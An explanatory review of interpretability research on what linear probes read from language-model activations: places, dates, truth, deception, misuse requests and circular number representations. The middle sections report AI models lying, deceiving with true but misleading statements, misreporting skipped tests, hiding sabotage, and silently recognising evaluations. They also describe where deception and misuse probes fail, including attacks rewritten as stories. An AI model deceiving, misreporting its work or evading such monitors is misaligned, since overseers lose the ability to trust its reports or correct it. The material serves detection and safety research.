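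Chen and colleagues suggest that the model was already doing about as well as it could, so only the harmful push had much effect. But moving the activation 80 steps away from the right answer might also damage it in other ways, and their comparison with random noise comes from a different test, in which a separate classifier predicted the country from the model's last layer. Moving Tokyo's activation towards the coordinates of Buenos Aires raised the scores for Argentina and Brazil and lowered those for Japan and China, though not by enough to change the answer. This is better evidence, because damage alone would be unlikely to favour South America. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) also objects that, because GPT-Neo learned to predict likely text, researchers should judge its answers by how probable they are, not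 by whether they are true.

A model can name a country without using coordinates, but it needs something like an order to compare two dates or latitudes. In *The Geometry of Numerical Reasoning*, El-Shangiti, Hiraoka and colleagues (2024) asked Llama-3-8B questions such as whether Cristiano was born before Messi. They used partial least squares, a form of linear regression that first reduces the activation to a few directions. With five directions, the regression predicted birth year, death year and latitude with an R² above 0.8. They then pushed the activation at the second name along the first of these directions and counted how many answers changed.

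For birth and death years, the push changed many more answers than a push in a random direction did, but only in about the first half of the layers. The birth-year result also held for Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B. For latitude, the push did little better than a random one. This is unsurprising, since Llama-3-8B answered at most 56% of the latitude questions correctly, compared with about 75% for birth and death years. A probe can thus read each city's latitude from a model that does little better than chance at picking which of two cities is further north.

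The birth-year result is the best evidence here that a language model uses such a direction to compare things. The evidence is weakened because El-Shangiti and colleagues counted every changed answer without checking whether the new date implied that change. None of these experiments includes Davis's test of whether a misplaced city leads to a wrong distance.

### Positions that the text describes

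Other studies have replaced famous places with positions that a model has to work out. *Can LLMs Learn to Map the World from Local Descriptions?* (2025) trained models on descriptions of how nearby places relate to each other, and the choice between a linear and a nonlinear probe mattered much more than in Llama-2. In one case, a linear probe predicted the two coordinates with an R² of 0.68 and 0.69, while a nonlinear one reached 0.99 on both. Chen and colleagues had also found that nonlinear probes did better on their small models, so the gain from a nonlinear probe is not always as tiny as it was in Llama-2.

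*From Human Cognition to Neural Activations* (2026) tested spatial reasoning in several models, including Qwen2.5-7B. Linear probes for the relevant positions peaked at an R² of only 0.37 to 0.40. Replacing activations in the middle layers with ones from a different spatial situation reliably shifted the answers towards that situation, so the models use some of this information. But the study found that the representations were fragile, differed between tasks and had a weak influence on the models' decisions.

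## Truth and deception in language models

A truth probe predicts whether a whole statement is true. To build one, researchers write statements such as "The city of Denver is in Vietnam", label each one true or false, run them through the model and fit a classifier to the activations at the end of each statement. Such a probe could help explain why a model writes something false. The model may never have learned the right answer, or its activations may contain the right answer even though its output is false, and the text alone doesn't show which.

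Ordinary training can produce the second kind of error. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) point out that a model trained to imitate people may repeat their misconceptions, and one trained to earn high ratings may write errors that the raters don't notice. People also can't label the training examples for an ordinary truth probe if they can't tell which statements are true, so Burns and colleagues looked for a way to fit the probe without labels.

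### A probe without labels

The method, Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), starts from yes-or-no questions such as "Are cats mammals?". It writes out each question twice, once answered "Yes" (x⁺) and once answered "No" (x⁻). One of the two must be true, but the probe never receives the correct answer.

The two versions also differ in their last word, which would be much easier to detect than truth. To remove this difference, Burns and colleagues subtract the average activation of all the "Yes" versions from each "Yes" version, and do the same for "No". They then fit a linear probe that gives each version a probability p of being true, by minimising the average over all questions of

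[p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}².

The squared difference is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, so a probe could minimize this term by answering 0.5 every time. The other term rules that answer out because it is small only if at least one of the probabilities is close to 0. For example, probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25. To answer the question, CCS averages p(x⁺) and 1 − p(x⁻), which for the first pair gives a probability of 0.85 for "Yes".

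A consistent probe that swaps true and false has the same loss as one that gets them the right way round. Burns and colleagues describe a possible way to tell the two apart without labels, but in their tests they counted whichever reading was more accurate, so no score could fall below 50%.

They tested CCS on ten sets of questions, including film reviews, news topics and common-sense reasoning. The table gives average accuracy in percent. The last column is for a linear probe fitted with labels, and the averages leave out a sixth model that had trained on most of the questions:

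| Model | Model's own answers | CCS | Probe with labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 64.3 | 62.1 | 79.8 |
| DeBERTa | 76.3 | 78.5 | 86.1 |
| GPT-J | 56.0 | 61.7 | 78.1 |
| T5 | 58.8 | 71.5 | 84.6 |
| UnifiedQA | 80.4 | 82.1 | 89.8 |
| Average | 67.2 | 71.2 | 83.7 |

CCS was four points more accurate than the models' own answers, although T5 alone accounts for more than half of that gain. Its accuracy varied about half as much with the wording of the question. But it was 12.5 points less accurate than the probe trained with labels, so it missed much of the information a linear probe can extract.

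The experiment closest to the original aim put a series of wrongly answered questions before the real one. These had little effect on most models, but UnifiedQA's accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS on the same model rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. This is a good demonstration that activations can contain an answer that the output doesn't, but it comes from a single model that was copying a pattern of mistakes.

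The CCS loss does not refer to truth, so a probe can minimize it equally well by detecting any other property that exactly one statement in each pair has, such as being the answer a particular character in the text would give. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) makes the related objection that, after CCS removes the difference between "Yes" and "No", the most prominent remaining difference between the two versions need not be the model's knowledge.

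### The difference between two averages

In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) returned to using labels and focused on designing the statements. They used fixed templates to write simple, uncontroversial statements about which country a city is in, what a Spanish word means, and which of two numbers is larger. They also added versions with "not" and joined pairs of city statements with "and" or "or". For harder tests, they used three more varied collections of statements from earlier studies.

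A probe meant to detect truth could easily detect plausible text instead, since true sentences are often more probable. The negated statements help distinguish the two. After "The city of Paris is not in", Llama-2-70B assigns "France" the highest probability of any country, which makes the sentence false. The correlation between a statement's truth and its probability was 0.85 for the plain city statements and −0.63 for the negated ones. Marks and Tegmark also made a collection of nonfactual text that ended in either the most likely token or the hundredth most likely, to test how well a probe for plausibility alone would perform.

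To find out where to probe, Marks and Tegmark gave Llama-2-13B a few statements marked TRUE or FALSE, followed by "The city of Chicago is in Canada. This statement is:". They then replaced one activation at a time with the corresponding activation from the same prompt with "Toronto" instead of "Chicago". Three groups of activations could change the answer. The first was over the city's name, the second was over the last word of the statement and its full stop, and the third was at the end of the prompt, where the model was about to answer. They fitted their probes to the second group, where the model seems to collect information about the whole sentence.

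Their main probe involves no fitting procedure at all. They took the average activation of the true statements, μ⁺, and of the false ones, μ⁻, and used

θ = μ⁺ − μ⁻

as the concept direction. The probability that a statement is true is then σ(θ·h), with the activations centred so that their overall average is zero.

Marks and Tegmark made this choice because the best direction for reading a concept can differ from the direction that stores it. If the true and false statements differ on average only in truth, subtracting their average activations cancels everything else and leaves the storage direction. Logistic regression instead tilts its weights to avoid interference from other features, as the weights for "cat" had to avoid "happy", which makes it better for classifying but worse for editing. When Marks and Tegmark tested the probe on statements of the same kind as its training data, they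 multiplied θ by the inverse of the covariance matrix (a table of how the activation's coordinates vary together within each class), which produces a similar tilt.

### From numbers to Spanish words

If a model has one direction for truth, a probe fitted to statements on one subject should work on others. In Llama-2-13B and 70B, probes fitted only to comparisons of numbers classified statements about Spanish translations as true or false with over 95% accuracy. The two subjects have almost no vocabulary in common, so a probe that relied on particular words would have failed.

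Transfer was worse in the 7-billion-parameter model, and even the 13B model had no single direction that separated true from false statements of every kind. In the 13B model, true and false statements of the form "x is larger than y" separated along one direction, and those with "smaller" separated along nearly the opposite direction. In the 70B model, the two directions were aligned. Marks and Tegmark infer that larger models develop a more general representation of truth. This inference is reasonable, but it rests on three models from one family.

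Probes trained to distinguish likely from unlikely text separated true statements from false ones well on datasets where the true statements are also the likely ones, but did worse than chance where truth and likelihood conflict. Likelihood therefore can't account for the truth probes' results, though other word statistics might still explain part of them.

*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) offers one explanation of why a model that only predicts text would separate true statements from false ones. True statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near false ones, so whether the earlier statements are true helps to predict what comes next. The researchers trained a one-layer transformer on artificial text with this property and saw a truth direction form. The model memorised individual facts within a few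 steps, then took much longer to separate true from false.

### Making the model call a falsehood true

Marks and Tegmark then added θ to the activations of false Spanish translations and subtracted it from those of true ones. They scaled θ so that adding it to the average false statement would give the same probe score as the average true one. The prompt ended with "This statement is:", and they recorded the probability of "TRUE" minus that of "FALSE".

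Suppose that this difference is normally 0.8 for true statements and −0.6 for false ones, and that the edit raises the false ones to 0.5. The edit has then covered 1.1 of the 1.4 between them, a normalised effect of 0.79. A score of 0 means that nothing changed, and 1 means that the model labelled false statements as confidently as it labels true ones. These are some of the results:

| Training statements | Probe | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
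|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities, plain and negated | Logistic regression | 0.33 | 0.52 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| | CCS | 0.31 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.96 |
| | Difference in means | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| Numbers, larger and smaller | Logistic regression | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.54 | 1.02 |
| | CCS | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.57 | 1.02 |
| | Difference in means | 0.26 | 0.53 | 0.66 | 1.03 |
| Likely and unlikely text | Logistic regression | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.46 |
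| | Difference in means | 0.70 | 0.54 | 0.68 | 0.27 |

The three kinds of probe classified the translations about equally well, but their directions had very different effects on the 13B model. Across all the truth datasets, the difference-in-means direction had the largest effect in 14 of 16 comparisons. This fits the argument about storage directions, and it means a probe's accuracy is a poor guide to whether its direction is the right one to shift activations along.

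The last row complicates the interpretation, because a direction fitted to text with no truth value moved the 13B model most of the way from "FALSE" to "TRUE". Marks and Tegmark point out that truth and probability are strongly correlated (0.95) among the Spanish translations, so on this test a push towards "probable" may look like a push towards "true". The direction fitted to plain and negated statements about cities is better evidence, because probable statements tend to be true in one half of that collection and false in the other. It also had a larger effect in all four columns.

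### The word "not"

Truth probes had already drawn a serious objection. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) tested CCS and a 2023 probe by Azaria and Mitchell, and found that both fail to generalise in very basic ways. Most plainly, a probe fitted to ordinary statements was unreliable on statements containing "not". They used LLaMA-30B, according to their shorter post, *Still No Lie Detector for LLMs*.

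A little algebra shows how this can happen to an otherwise accurate probe. Let t be 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let n be 1 for a plain statement and −1 for a negated one. Their product, t × n, is 1 whenever the two things named belong together. "Paris is in France" is true and plain, and "Paris is not in France" is false and negated, so both give 1. Marks and Tegmark suggest that models represent something like this association as well as truth. Suppose the activation stores truth along g and association along a, at right angles:

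h = t g + t n a.

In plain statements truth and association always agree, so the difference in means is 2(g + a), a mixture of the two. When this probe meets a negated statement, its score is

2(g + a) · (t g − t a) = 2t(‖g‖² − ‖a‖²).

If the model stores association more strongly than truth, the probe gets negated statements backwards. If the two are equally strong, the probe cannot tell true negated statements from false ones. It gets them right only if truth is stronger. Marks and Tegmark saw the same progression across the layers of Llama-2-13B. The directions for plain and negated city statements were opposite in early layers, then at right angles, and finally aligned.

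The formula also gives a remedy, which is to train on equal numbers of plain and negated statements. Association then cancels out of the averages, and the difference in means is 2g. Adding negated statements about cities to the training set did improve Marks and Tegmark's probes, mainly on negated Spanish translations.

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024) addressed the negation objection in *Truth is Universal*. They found that true and false statements separate within a plane, a two-dimensional subspace of the much larger activation space, in models that included Gemma-7B, Llama-2-13B and Llama-3-8B. One of the three researchers explained in a comment on *Iterative Refinement Stages of Lying in LLMs* that negated statements separate along a different direction from plain ones. In the notation above, the direction is g − a for negated statements and g + a for plain ones, and both lie in the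 plane that contains g and a. A probe that uses this plane can pick out the part of it that represents "true" in both kinds of sentence.

In *Truth is Universal*, a classifier built on this result separated simple true and false statements with 94% accuracy. On a harder test, which used lies that a language model told in 52 realistic scenarios, its accuracy was 93.8%, plus or minus 1.5 points, according to the paper's conference slides.

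This reply is convincing on negation, but it depends on someone having noticed that negation matters and included negated statements in the training data. A similar problem arose with disc colour in Othello, where the labels reversed depending on whose turn it was. Other variables could reverse a truth probe in the same way.

### Whether a readable truth value is a belief

Levinstein and Herrmann also argued that, for conceptual reasons, such methods are unlikely to succeed even if language models have beliefs. The journal version of *Still no lie detector for language models* rejects several arguments that language models cannot have beliefs and treats the question as empirical.

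Marks and Tegmark acknowledge that simple, uncontroversial statements can't separate "true" from "commonly believed" or "verifiable". Probes for these three properties would score the same on whether Paris is in France but differently on a popular misconception, where a lie detector would be most useful.

A belief is also supposed to guide what its owner does. The interventions changed the model's answers, which is some evidence that the direction plays this role. But the prompt asked the model to label a statement true or false, so the experiment shows that the direction matters for that task, but not whether the model uses it when writing an essay or reporting on its own work.

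### False statements and intent to mislead

Even a perfect truth probe would not be a deception detector. Falsehood is a property of a sentence, while deception depends on what the speaker is trying to do, and either can occur without the other:

| | Trying to mislead | Not trying to mislead |
|---|---|---|
| False statement | A lie | A mistake, a line in a story, a wrong answer that the user asked for |
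| True statement | "All the tests I ran passed", from a model that skipped the one it expected to fail | An honest answer |

Deception of the kind in the lower left cell occurs in practice. Berger (2026), in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, tested three open models and found that some of them reliably deceive with misleading statements that are not false. A probe that detects only whether a statement is true would miss this deception. In the upper right cell, the same probe would make the opposite error and flag a false statement as deceptive when it is not. Marks and Tegmark give the example of a model that places Paris in Egypt because the user told it to answer incorrectly.

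Researchers need to label lies using criteria they can observe. In one experiment with Liars' Bench, a collection of model replies labelled honest or dishonest, *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) counts a reply as a lie if the model was instructed to deceive and gave a wrong answer to a question it otherwise answers correctly. This definition excludes honest mistakes, but it also excludes replies that are true but misleading and any deception that nobody asked for.

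Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues introduced the best-known deception probe in 2025. They tried to capture intent by contrasting instructions to be honest with instructions to deceive. The training examples are simple, but the researchers hoped the resulting direction would also appear when a model deceives without being told to. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) reports that the probe transferred well to strategic deception absent from its training data, with an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.999. AUROC is the chance that the probe scores a randomly chosen deceptive response above a randomly chosen honest one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

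A probe with an AUROC this high can still raise many false alarms. Suppose that one response in 1,000 is deceptive, and that a probe catches 95% of the deceptive responses but also flags 1% of the honest ones. In 100,000 responses, it would catch 95 deceptive ones and flag 999 honest ones, so more than nine in ten alarms would be false. Anyone who plans to run the probe on real traffic therefore learns more from its detection rate at a fixed, low false-alarm rate than from its AUROC.

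### Where deception probes fail

Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) later tested this design in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*. They report that probes trained on a contrasting pair of instructions sometimes fail in straightforward situations and sometimes flag responses that are not deceptive. The choice of instructions accounted for 70.6% of the variation in performance. They take this to mean that the instruction pair captures an intent to deceive, as its designers wanted, rather than the content of particular lies, but that such intent takes several forms.

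The best single probe for all kinds of deception raised the AUROC by only 0.032, while choosing the best probe for each kind raised it by 0.108. The larger figure overstates the benefit because the researchers chose those probes after seeing the results, though tests on synthetic data suggest that someone who knew the kind of deception in advance could do about as well. The researchers advise organisations to decide which kind of deception they are worried about and train a probe for it. This is sensible for known threats but doesn't help much with unexpected ones.

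Probes can also fail when models role-play. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) tested eight earlier linear probes, including Marks and Tegmark's and one from Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, on models playing characters who hold false views, and many failed. Because all eight were linear, the study attributes the differences in their performance mainly to their training data. It also notes that some "deception" probes were in effect trained to detect lies.

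*The Truth Was Never Gone* isolates one reason that truth probes fail. When a model is cooperating, the true answer and the answer it is about to give are the same, so a probe fitted only to cooperative examples could be reading either. When the model deceives, the two are opposite, and the probes fitted to cooperative examples had an AUROC near 0, which means they ranked true and false answers almost perfectly backwards. Probes fitted to a mixture of cooperative and deceptive examples reached an AUROC of 1.000 at the last layer. This also worked for a model that had learned from rewards to deceive and answered falsely every time. The negation problem has the same structure, and the same remedy of fitting the probe to both kinds of example works for both problems.

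The remedy requires examples of the model deceiving, labelled with the right answers. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, 2026) tested how well detectors work on a different kind of deception. Most studies ask models to lie. Cooney also used 13 models trained to say the opposite of what they believe. These models might simply have learned the false answers, so Cooney checked for the hidden beliefs in their written reasoning and confirmed that the beliefs carried over to new tasks.

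All four detectors, including two activation probes, were better at detecting lies told on request when the model was more capable, across 31 open models with 2 billion to 1 trillion parameters. Both probes did much worse on the 13 trained models, as did a detector based on the probabilities of the model's answers. Only the fourth detector, another language model that read the written reasoning, still did well, with a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on lies and on honest replies) of 0.82. That comparison is partly unfair because Cooney had selected models whose beliefs were visible in their reasoning. Cooney concludes that current lie detectors can't support confident claims about what a model believes.

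It is unclear whether training a model to deceive is what defeats the probes. *The Truth Was Never Gone* at first appeared to find a difference between deception learned from rewards and deception on instruction, but the difference did not recur in other model families once the behaviour was matched. More encouragingly, *Telling FIBS* (2026) fits a separate linear probe at each of six layers, from 30% to 90% of the way through the model, and reports that probes detect sabotage and deception that the model doesn't put into words. The probes were trained on labels that mark falsehoods, but they proved useful for detecting more than false statements.

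### Probes in deployed systems

Companies already run probes on their products, mostly to detect dangerous requests from users. This is easier than detecting deception, because an expert can label a request by reading it, without any theory of what the model believes. Probes are attractive here because they use activations the model computes anyway, while a second language model that reads every conversation can double the cost of the service.

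*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) describes how Google DeepMind built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The team worked on Gemini 2.5 Flash, and their results informed the probes that Google now uses in Gemini. The plain linear probe scores each token by taking a weighted sum of its activation, then averages the scores. Some test prompts were up to a million tokens long, and averaging does not work at that length. If 50 tokens of an attack each score 4 and the 900,000 tokens of computer code around them each score −1, the average is almost exactly −1.

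The obvious alternative is to take the highest score anywhere in the prompt, smoothed over neighbouring tokens. But a long prompt gives the probe many chances to be wrong, so harmless ones set it off. The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected is a compromise. It passes each activation through a small nonlinear network, which gives the token a score vⱼ and a weight αⱼ. It then computes the weighted average

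Σ αⱼvⱼ / Σ αⱼ

over every run of ten consecutive tokens and keeps the highest. The table gives error rates in percent. The final column combines all of the tests and counts a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack:

| Detector | False alarms, long harmless prompts | Missed, short attacks | Missed, attacks in long prompts | Missed, known jailbreaks | Weighted error |
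|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average | 0.5 | 13.7 | 99.1 | 70.5 | 6.2 |
| Linear probe, highest smoothed score | 13.6 | 11.4 | 1.7 | 3.0 | 8.6 |
| Selected probe | 1.2 | 8.6 | 3.0 | 2.4 | 2.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash reading the prompt | 0.7 | 8.6 | 6.1 | 8.7 | 2.0 |

The plain linear probe missed 99% of the attacks in long prompts but was only a few points behind the other probes on short ones. Its direction was evidently adequate, and the main problem was how it combined the tokens. The selected probe, trained only on short prompts, was nearly as accurate as Gemini 2.5 Flash at less than one ten-thousandth of the cost. Training a probe directly on long prompts gave a similar result, but the training cost 22 times as much.

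Kramár and colleagues got the best results by combining the probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash. The probe classifies the clear cases and passes the uncertain ones, about 8%, to Flash. The combination made fewer errors than either did alone, although the margins of error overlap, and it cost about a fiftieth as much as running Flash on every case. Determined attackers remain a problem. When Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote the attacks as stories, the selected probe missed 42% of them and Flash missed 21%.

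Anthropic has built a similar system, which it uses against requests concerning chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *AI Safety at the Frontier: Paper Highlights of January 2026* notes that Anthropic's system also uses a probe first and a language model for doubtful cases, but that it reads all layers, while Google's reads one, and examines the model's replies as well as the requests. Both systems look for misuse by people rather than misbehaviour by the model.

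*Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026), the newest work on misuse, has the same limitation. It takes its training labels from another language model and leaves open whether its probes would transfer to other deployed systems or withstand a model trying to avoid detection.

In December 2026, Lindsey reported in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. A monitor that reads only text could miss more as this trend continues, so Lindsey considers it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy methods that inspect activations directly.

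Besides linear probes, researchers at Anthropic use tools that turn activations into text. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) built one such tool from two copies of a language model. They trained one copy to describe an activation in words and the other to reconstruct the activation from that description. Nobody has to choose a concept or label examples in advance. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions revealed cases where the model appeared to recognise that it was being tested but did not say so. The researchers supported these findings with independent methods.

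## Days, months and numbers: concepts stored as curves

A truth probe needs only one direction, because a simple statement is either true or false. The days of the week fit better on a circle, where each day can be next to the days before and after it. If a network stored them in order along one direction, Sunday and Monday would be at opposite ends, six steps apart, although one follows the other.

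### Reading a circle with two linear probes

Number the days from 0 for Monday to 6 for Sunday, and place day k at the point

(cos 2πk/7, sin 2πk/7).

Monday is then at (1, 0), Tuesday at about (0.62, 0.78) and Sunday at about (0.62, −0.78). Both of Monday's neighbours are 0.87 away from it, while Thursday and Friday are 1.95 away.

Suppose a layer contains this circle in two of its many dimensions. The best linear regression for k has an R² of only 0.66 and puts Monday later in the week than Wednesday. But two linear regressions can predict the cosine and the sine exactly. The only nonlinear step is converting those two numbers into an angle, which gives the day.

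A linear classifier that chooses among the seven days would also succeed, because each day lies further out in its own direction than any other day does. It would do just as well if the network stored the days along seven unrelated directions, so its accuracy doesn't show that the days lie on a circle.

### When two dimensions can't be split

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, defined what it means for a feature to need more than one dimension. A feature, in their sense, turns an input into a list of numbers. It is reducible if some rotation and shift of the space splits the list into two parts, a and b, in one of two ways:

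- The parts are statistically independent, so p(a, b) = p(a) p(b). Latitude and longitude might be an example.
- The feature is a mixture, in which some of the inputs lie within fewer dimensions and the rest lie elsewhere. Breeds of dog might be an example, with a separate direction for each breed.

A feature that can't be split in either way, such as a circle, is irreducible. Points on the circle satisfy x² + y² = 1, so knowing x leaves at most two possible values for y, however the circle is rotated. A straight line meets the circle in at most two points, so almost none of the circle lies on any one line.

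Real activations are noisy, so Engels and colleagues measure how closely a feature meets each condition. The separability index is the smallest mutual information between the two axes over all rotations. The mixture index is the largest share of points that fall in a narrow band around a straight line. An irreducible feature has a high separability index and a low mixture index. Seven separate points fit the definition less well than a full circle, since a line can always pass through two of them.

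Engels and colleagues searched for such features using sparse autoencoders trained on GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. Training penalises an autoencoder for using many components at once, so it tends to cover a circle with many similar components around the ring instead of two axes. They therefore grouped components that point in similar directions, rebuilt the activations from one group at a time, and plotted the results. In GPT-2, the days, the months and the years of the twentieth century each formed a circle in the right order, as did the days and months in Mistral. Among 1,000 groups in GPT-2, the three circles ranked 9th, 15th and 28th on the two indices combined. It is unclear why they found so few other interpretable features.

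### Changing the day in a question

Engels and colleagues then asked the models to complete sentences such as "Two days from Monday is" and "Four months from January is". These are the numbers of correct answers:

| Model | Days, out of 49 | Months, out of 144 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 29 | 143 |
| Mistral 7B | 31 | 125 |
| GPT-2 | 8 | 10 |
| Guessing | 7 | 12 |

GPT-2 has the circles but does no better than guessing, so a model can have this geometry without being able to calculate with it.

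For the other two models, the researchers fitted a circular probe at the token that names the day. The probe predicts the cosine and sine from the five directions in which the activations vary most. To change Monday to Thursday, for example, they moved the activation to Thursday's ideal point on the circle and set the rest of the activation to its average over all the questions. In early layers, this affected the answer almost as much as copying in the whole activation from a question about Thursday. After the edit, only the position in the plane of the circle distinguished one day from another, so that plane must contain enough information for the model to identify the day.

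The plane from the sparse autoencoder worked nearly as well, although nobody had fitted it to these questions. It also transferred better between layers. When the researchers used probes from layer 8 of Mistral to edit layer 6, the autoencoder's plane still changed the answers, while the ordinary circular probe had almost no effect.

### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found circles in the way three language models store the numbers from 0 to 99. They modelled the activation for a number a as a weighted combination of

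a, cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T), for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100.

A line combined with one circle makes a helix, the shape of a coiled spring. This "generalized helix" combines one line with four circles. The circle with period 2 separates odd from even numbers, and the circle with period 10 represents the last digit.

Adding two numbers then amounts to adding angles. For 37 + 25, the period-10 circle has 37 at 7/10 of a turn and 25 at 5/10. These add up to 12/10, the same position as 2/10, so the last digit is 2. On the period-100 circle, 0.37 and 0.25 of a turn add up to 0.62, the position of 62. In GPT-J, attention heads mostly in layers 9 to 14 copy the two helices to the last token, neurons in layers 14 to 18 combine them into a helix for the sum, and later layers use that helix to produce the answer.

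To test the helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark gave GPT-J a problem with the wrong first number, replaced that number's activation with a fitted version for the right one, and measured how much the score for the right answer rose:

| Problem | Real activation | Nine directions of greatest variation | Helix | Polynomial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a + b | 8.34 | 6.13 | 7.21 | 3.09 |
| a − 23 | 7.45 | 6.16 | 7.05 | 2.93 |
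| a ÷ 5, rounded down | 5.48 | 5.24 | 4.55 | 4.55 |
| a × 1.5 | 7.86 | 6.65 | 5.16 | 4.84 |

For addition, the helix preserved 86% of the effect of the real activation, while a helix fitted to the numbers in a random order had no such effect. The original helix did worse than the nine directions of greatest variation on multiplication and division, so the model probably stores something about numbers that the helix leaves out.

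### A circle of months, but ordinary addition

In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B stores the months in a circle. To find "six months after August", however, it adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February, instead of turning the circle halfway round.

The best evidence comes from copying the model's intermediate result from a question about months into a plain addition problem. In more than 60% of cases the model then wrote the expected sum, such as 14, or that sum plus 100, and it never wrote a month. The model could not have recovered 14 from a circle of twelve months, where 2 and 14 are the same point. The circle for the answer could be read reliably only from about layer 22, after the model had done the addition at layer 18. Just 28 neurons in layer 18, about 0.2% of the total, computed the sums for months, weekdays, hours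 and plain numbers.

This is compatible with the earlier interventions, in which Engels and colleagues changed the day or month at its own token. Those interventions show that the models read the day or month from the circle, but not that they rotate the circle to get the answer.

Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, used this account to improve the same model. They trained it to make its number circles for the month and the offset more perfectly circular, without scoring its answers. Accuracy on questions with offsets of up to 95 months rose from 36.3% to 73.3%, compared with 71.9% after ordinary training on the answers. But when they copied only the improved circles into the original model, its accuracy was 37.3%. The training must therefore have changed something outside those circles, and the account of how the model does this arithmetic is still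 incomplete.

### A curve behind a nearly perfect linear probe

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) examines how Claude 3.5 Haiku decides where to break lines in fixed-width text. The model has to track how many characters the current line contains. A linear probe predicted this count with an R² of 0.985, which looks like strong evidence for a single direction.

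The average activations for counts from 1 to 150 lie along a twisting curve, and six dimensions capture 95% of their variation. Gurnee and colleagues explain the curve as a compromise between a single straight line, which doesn't keep 150 values distinct enough, and 150 separate directions, which would use too much of the space. Some attention heads rotate the curve for the text line's width relative to the curve for the current count, so that the two match best when the text line is nearly full.

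In one prompt, the last line had 42 characters. Within only the six dimensions, replacing the average activation for 42 with the average for another count was enough to change whether the model started a new line. Erasing those dimensions had a large effect only where a line break came next. A high R² can come from a curve that happens to run mostly in one direction. This is also a reason for caution about the date probes.

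### Is there anything between Monday and Tuesday?

A smooth curve through the seven days suggests that the points between them may also have meaning. Engels and colleagues found some support for this in Mistral 7B, where "very early on Monday" lay slightly towards Sunday and "very late on Monday" slightly towards Tuesday. In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) fitted a curve through the days at layer 28 of Llama 3.1 8B. When they moved activations along the curve, the model's answers passed through the days in order. When they moved them in a straight line between two days, the answers jumped between days that aren't adjacent.

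Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, argue that the same model instead represents the days as seven separate states arranged in a circle. When they moved the activation at layer 2, the output changed little near each day and abruptly between days. They suggest that edits at layer 28 look smooth because few layers remain to process them.

Gupta and colleagues also tested what the gaps between days might represent. Adding a clock time moved a day by at most 6.3 degrees around the ring, where neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart, and phrases such as "very rainy" moved it about as far. Moving an activation halfway to the next day changed the hour the model predicted by less than 0.02 hours, while moving it the same distance in a direction outside the ring changed the prediction by one to two hours. Sentences that left it unclear which of two days was meant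 moved the activation towards the centre of the ring, not around it. This evidence is persuasive for weekdays, but weekdays are already separate things, and the researchers did not test a continuous quantity such as colour.

The waves that Karkada and colleagues derived from word statistics for places and dates also explain why the months form a circle, even if the gaps in it are empty. On a repeating cycle, the slowest waves are one sine and one cosine, which together trace a circle. In word embeddings, the circle remained even when they removed every sentence that mentions two months, because many other words vary with the season. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (2026) extends the argument from cycles to other symmetries, including those of major and minor chords, where it predicts the circle of fifths from music theory. Modell, Rubin-Delanchy and Whiteley (2025),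 in *The Origins of Representation Manifolds in Large Language Models*, add that the cosine similarity of two activations may reflect the distance between them along the curve. These explanations don't require the network to calculate with the circle, which is consistent with GPT-2's failure on the questions about days and months.

### Storing a sequence by size

Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024), in *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, found a more radical exception. They trained gated recurrent units (GRUs), networks that read one token at a time and keep a single running vector, to repeat sequences of up to nine tokens drawn from 30 symbols. The smallest networks stored a sequence roughly as

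h = s₁e(x₁) + s₂e(x₂) + s₃e(x₃) + …,

where e(x) is the vector for token x and the scales s₁, s₂, s₃ get rapidly smaller. A token has the same direction wherever it occurs, and its size shows its position.

Decimal notation works similarly. With scales of 1, 0.1 and 0.01, the sequence 3, 5, 2 becomes 3.52. No weighted sum can extract the final 2 from such numbers, because the 3 and the 5 have to be removed first. The network removes them as it writes, by outputting the largest token, subtracting it, and moving on to the next. Csordás and colleagues call these encodings "onion representations".

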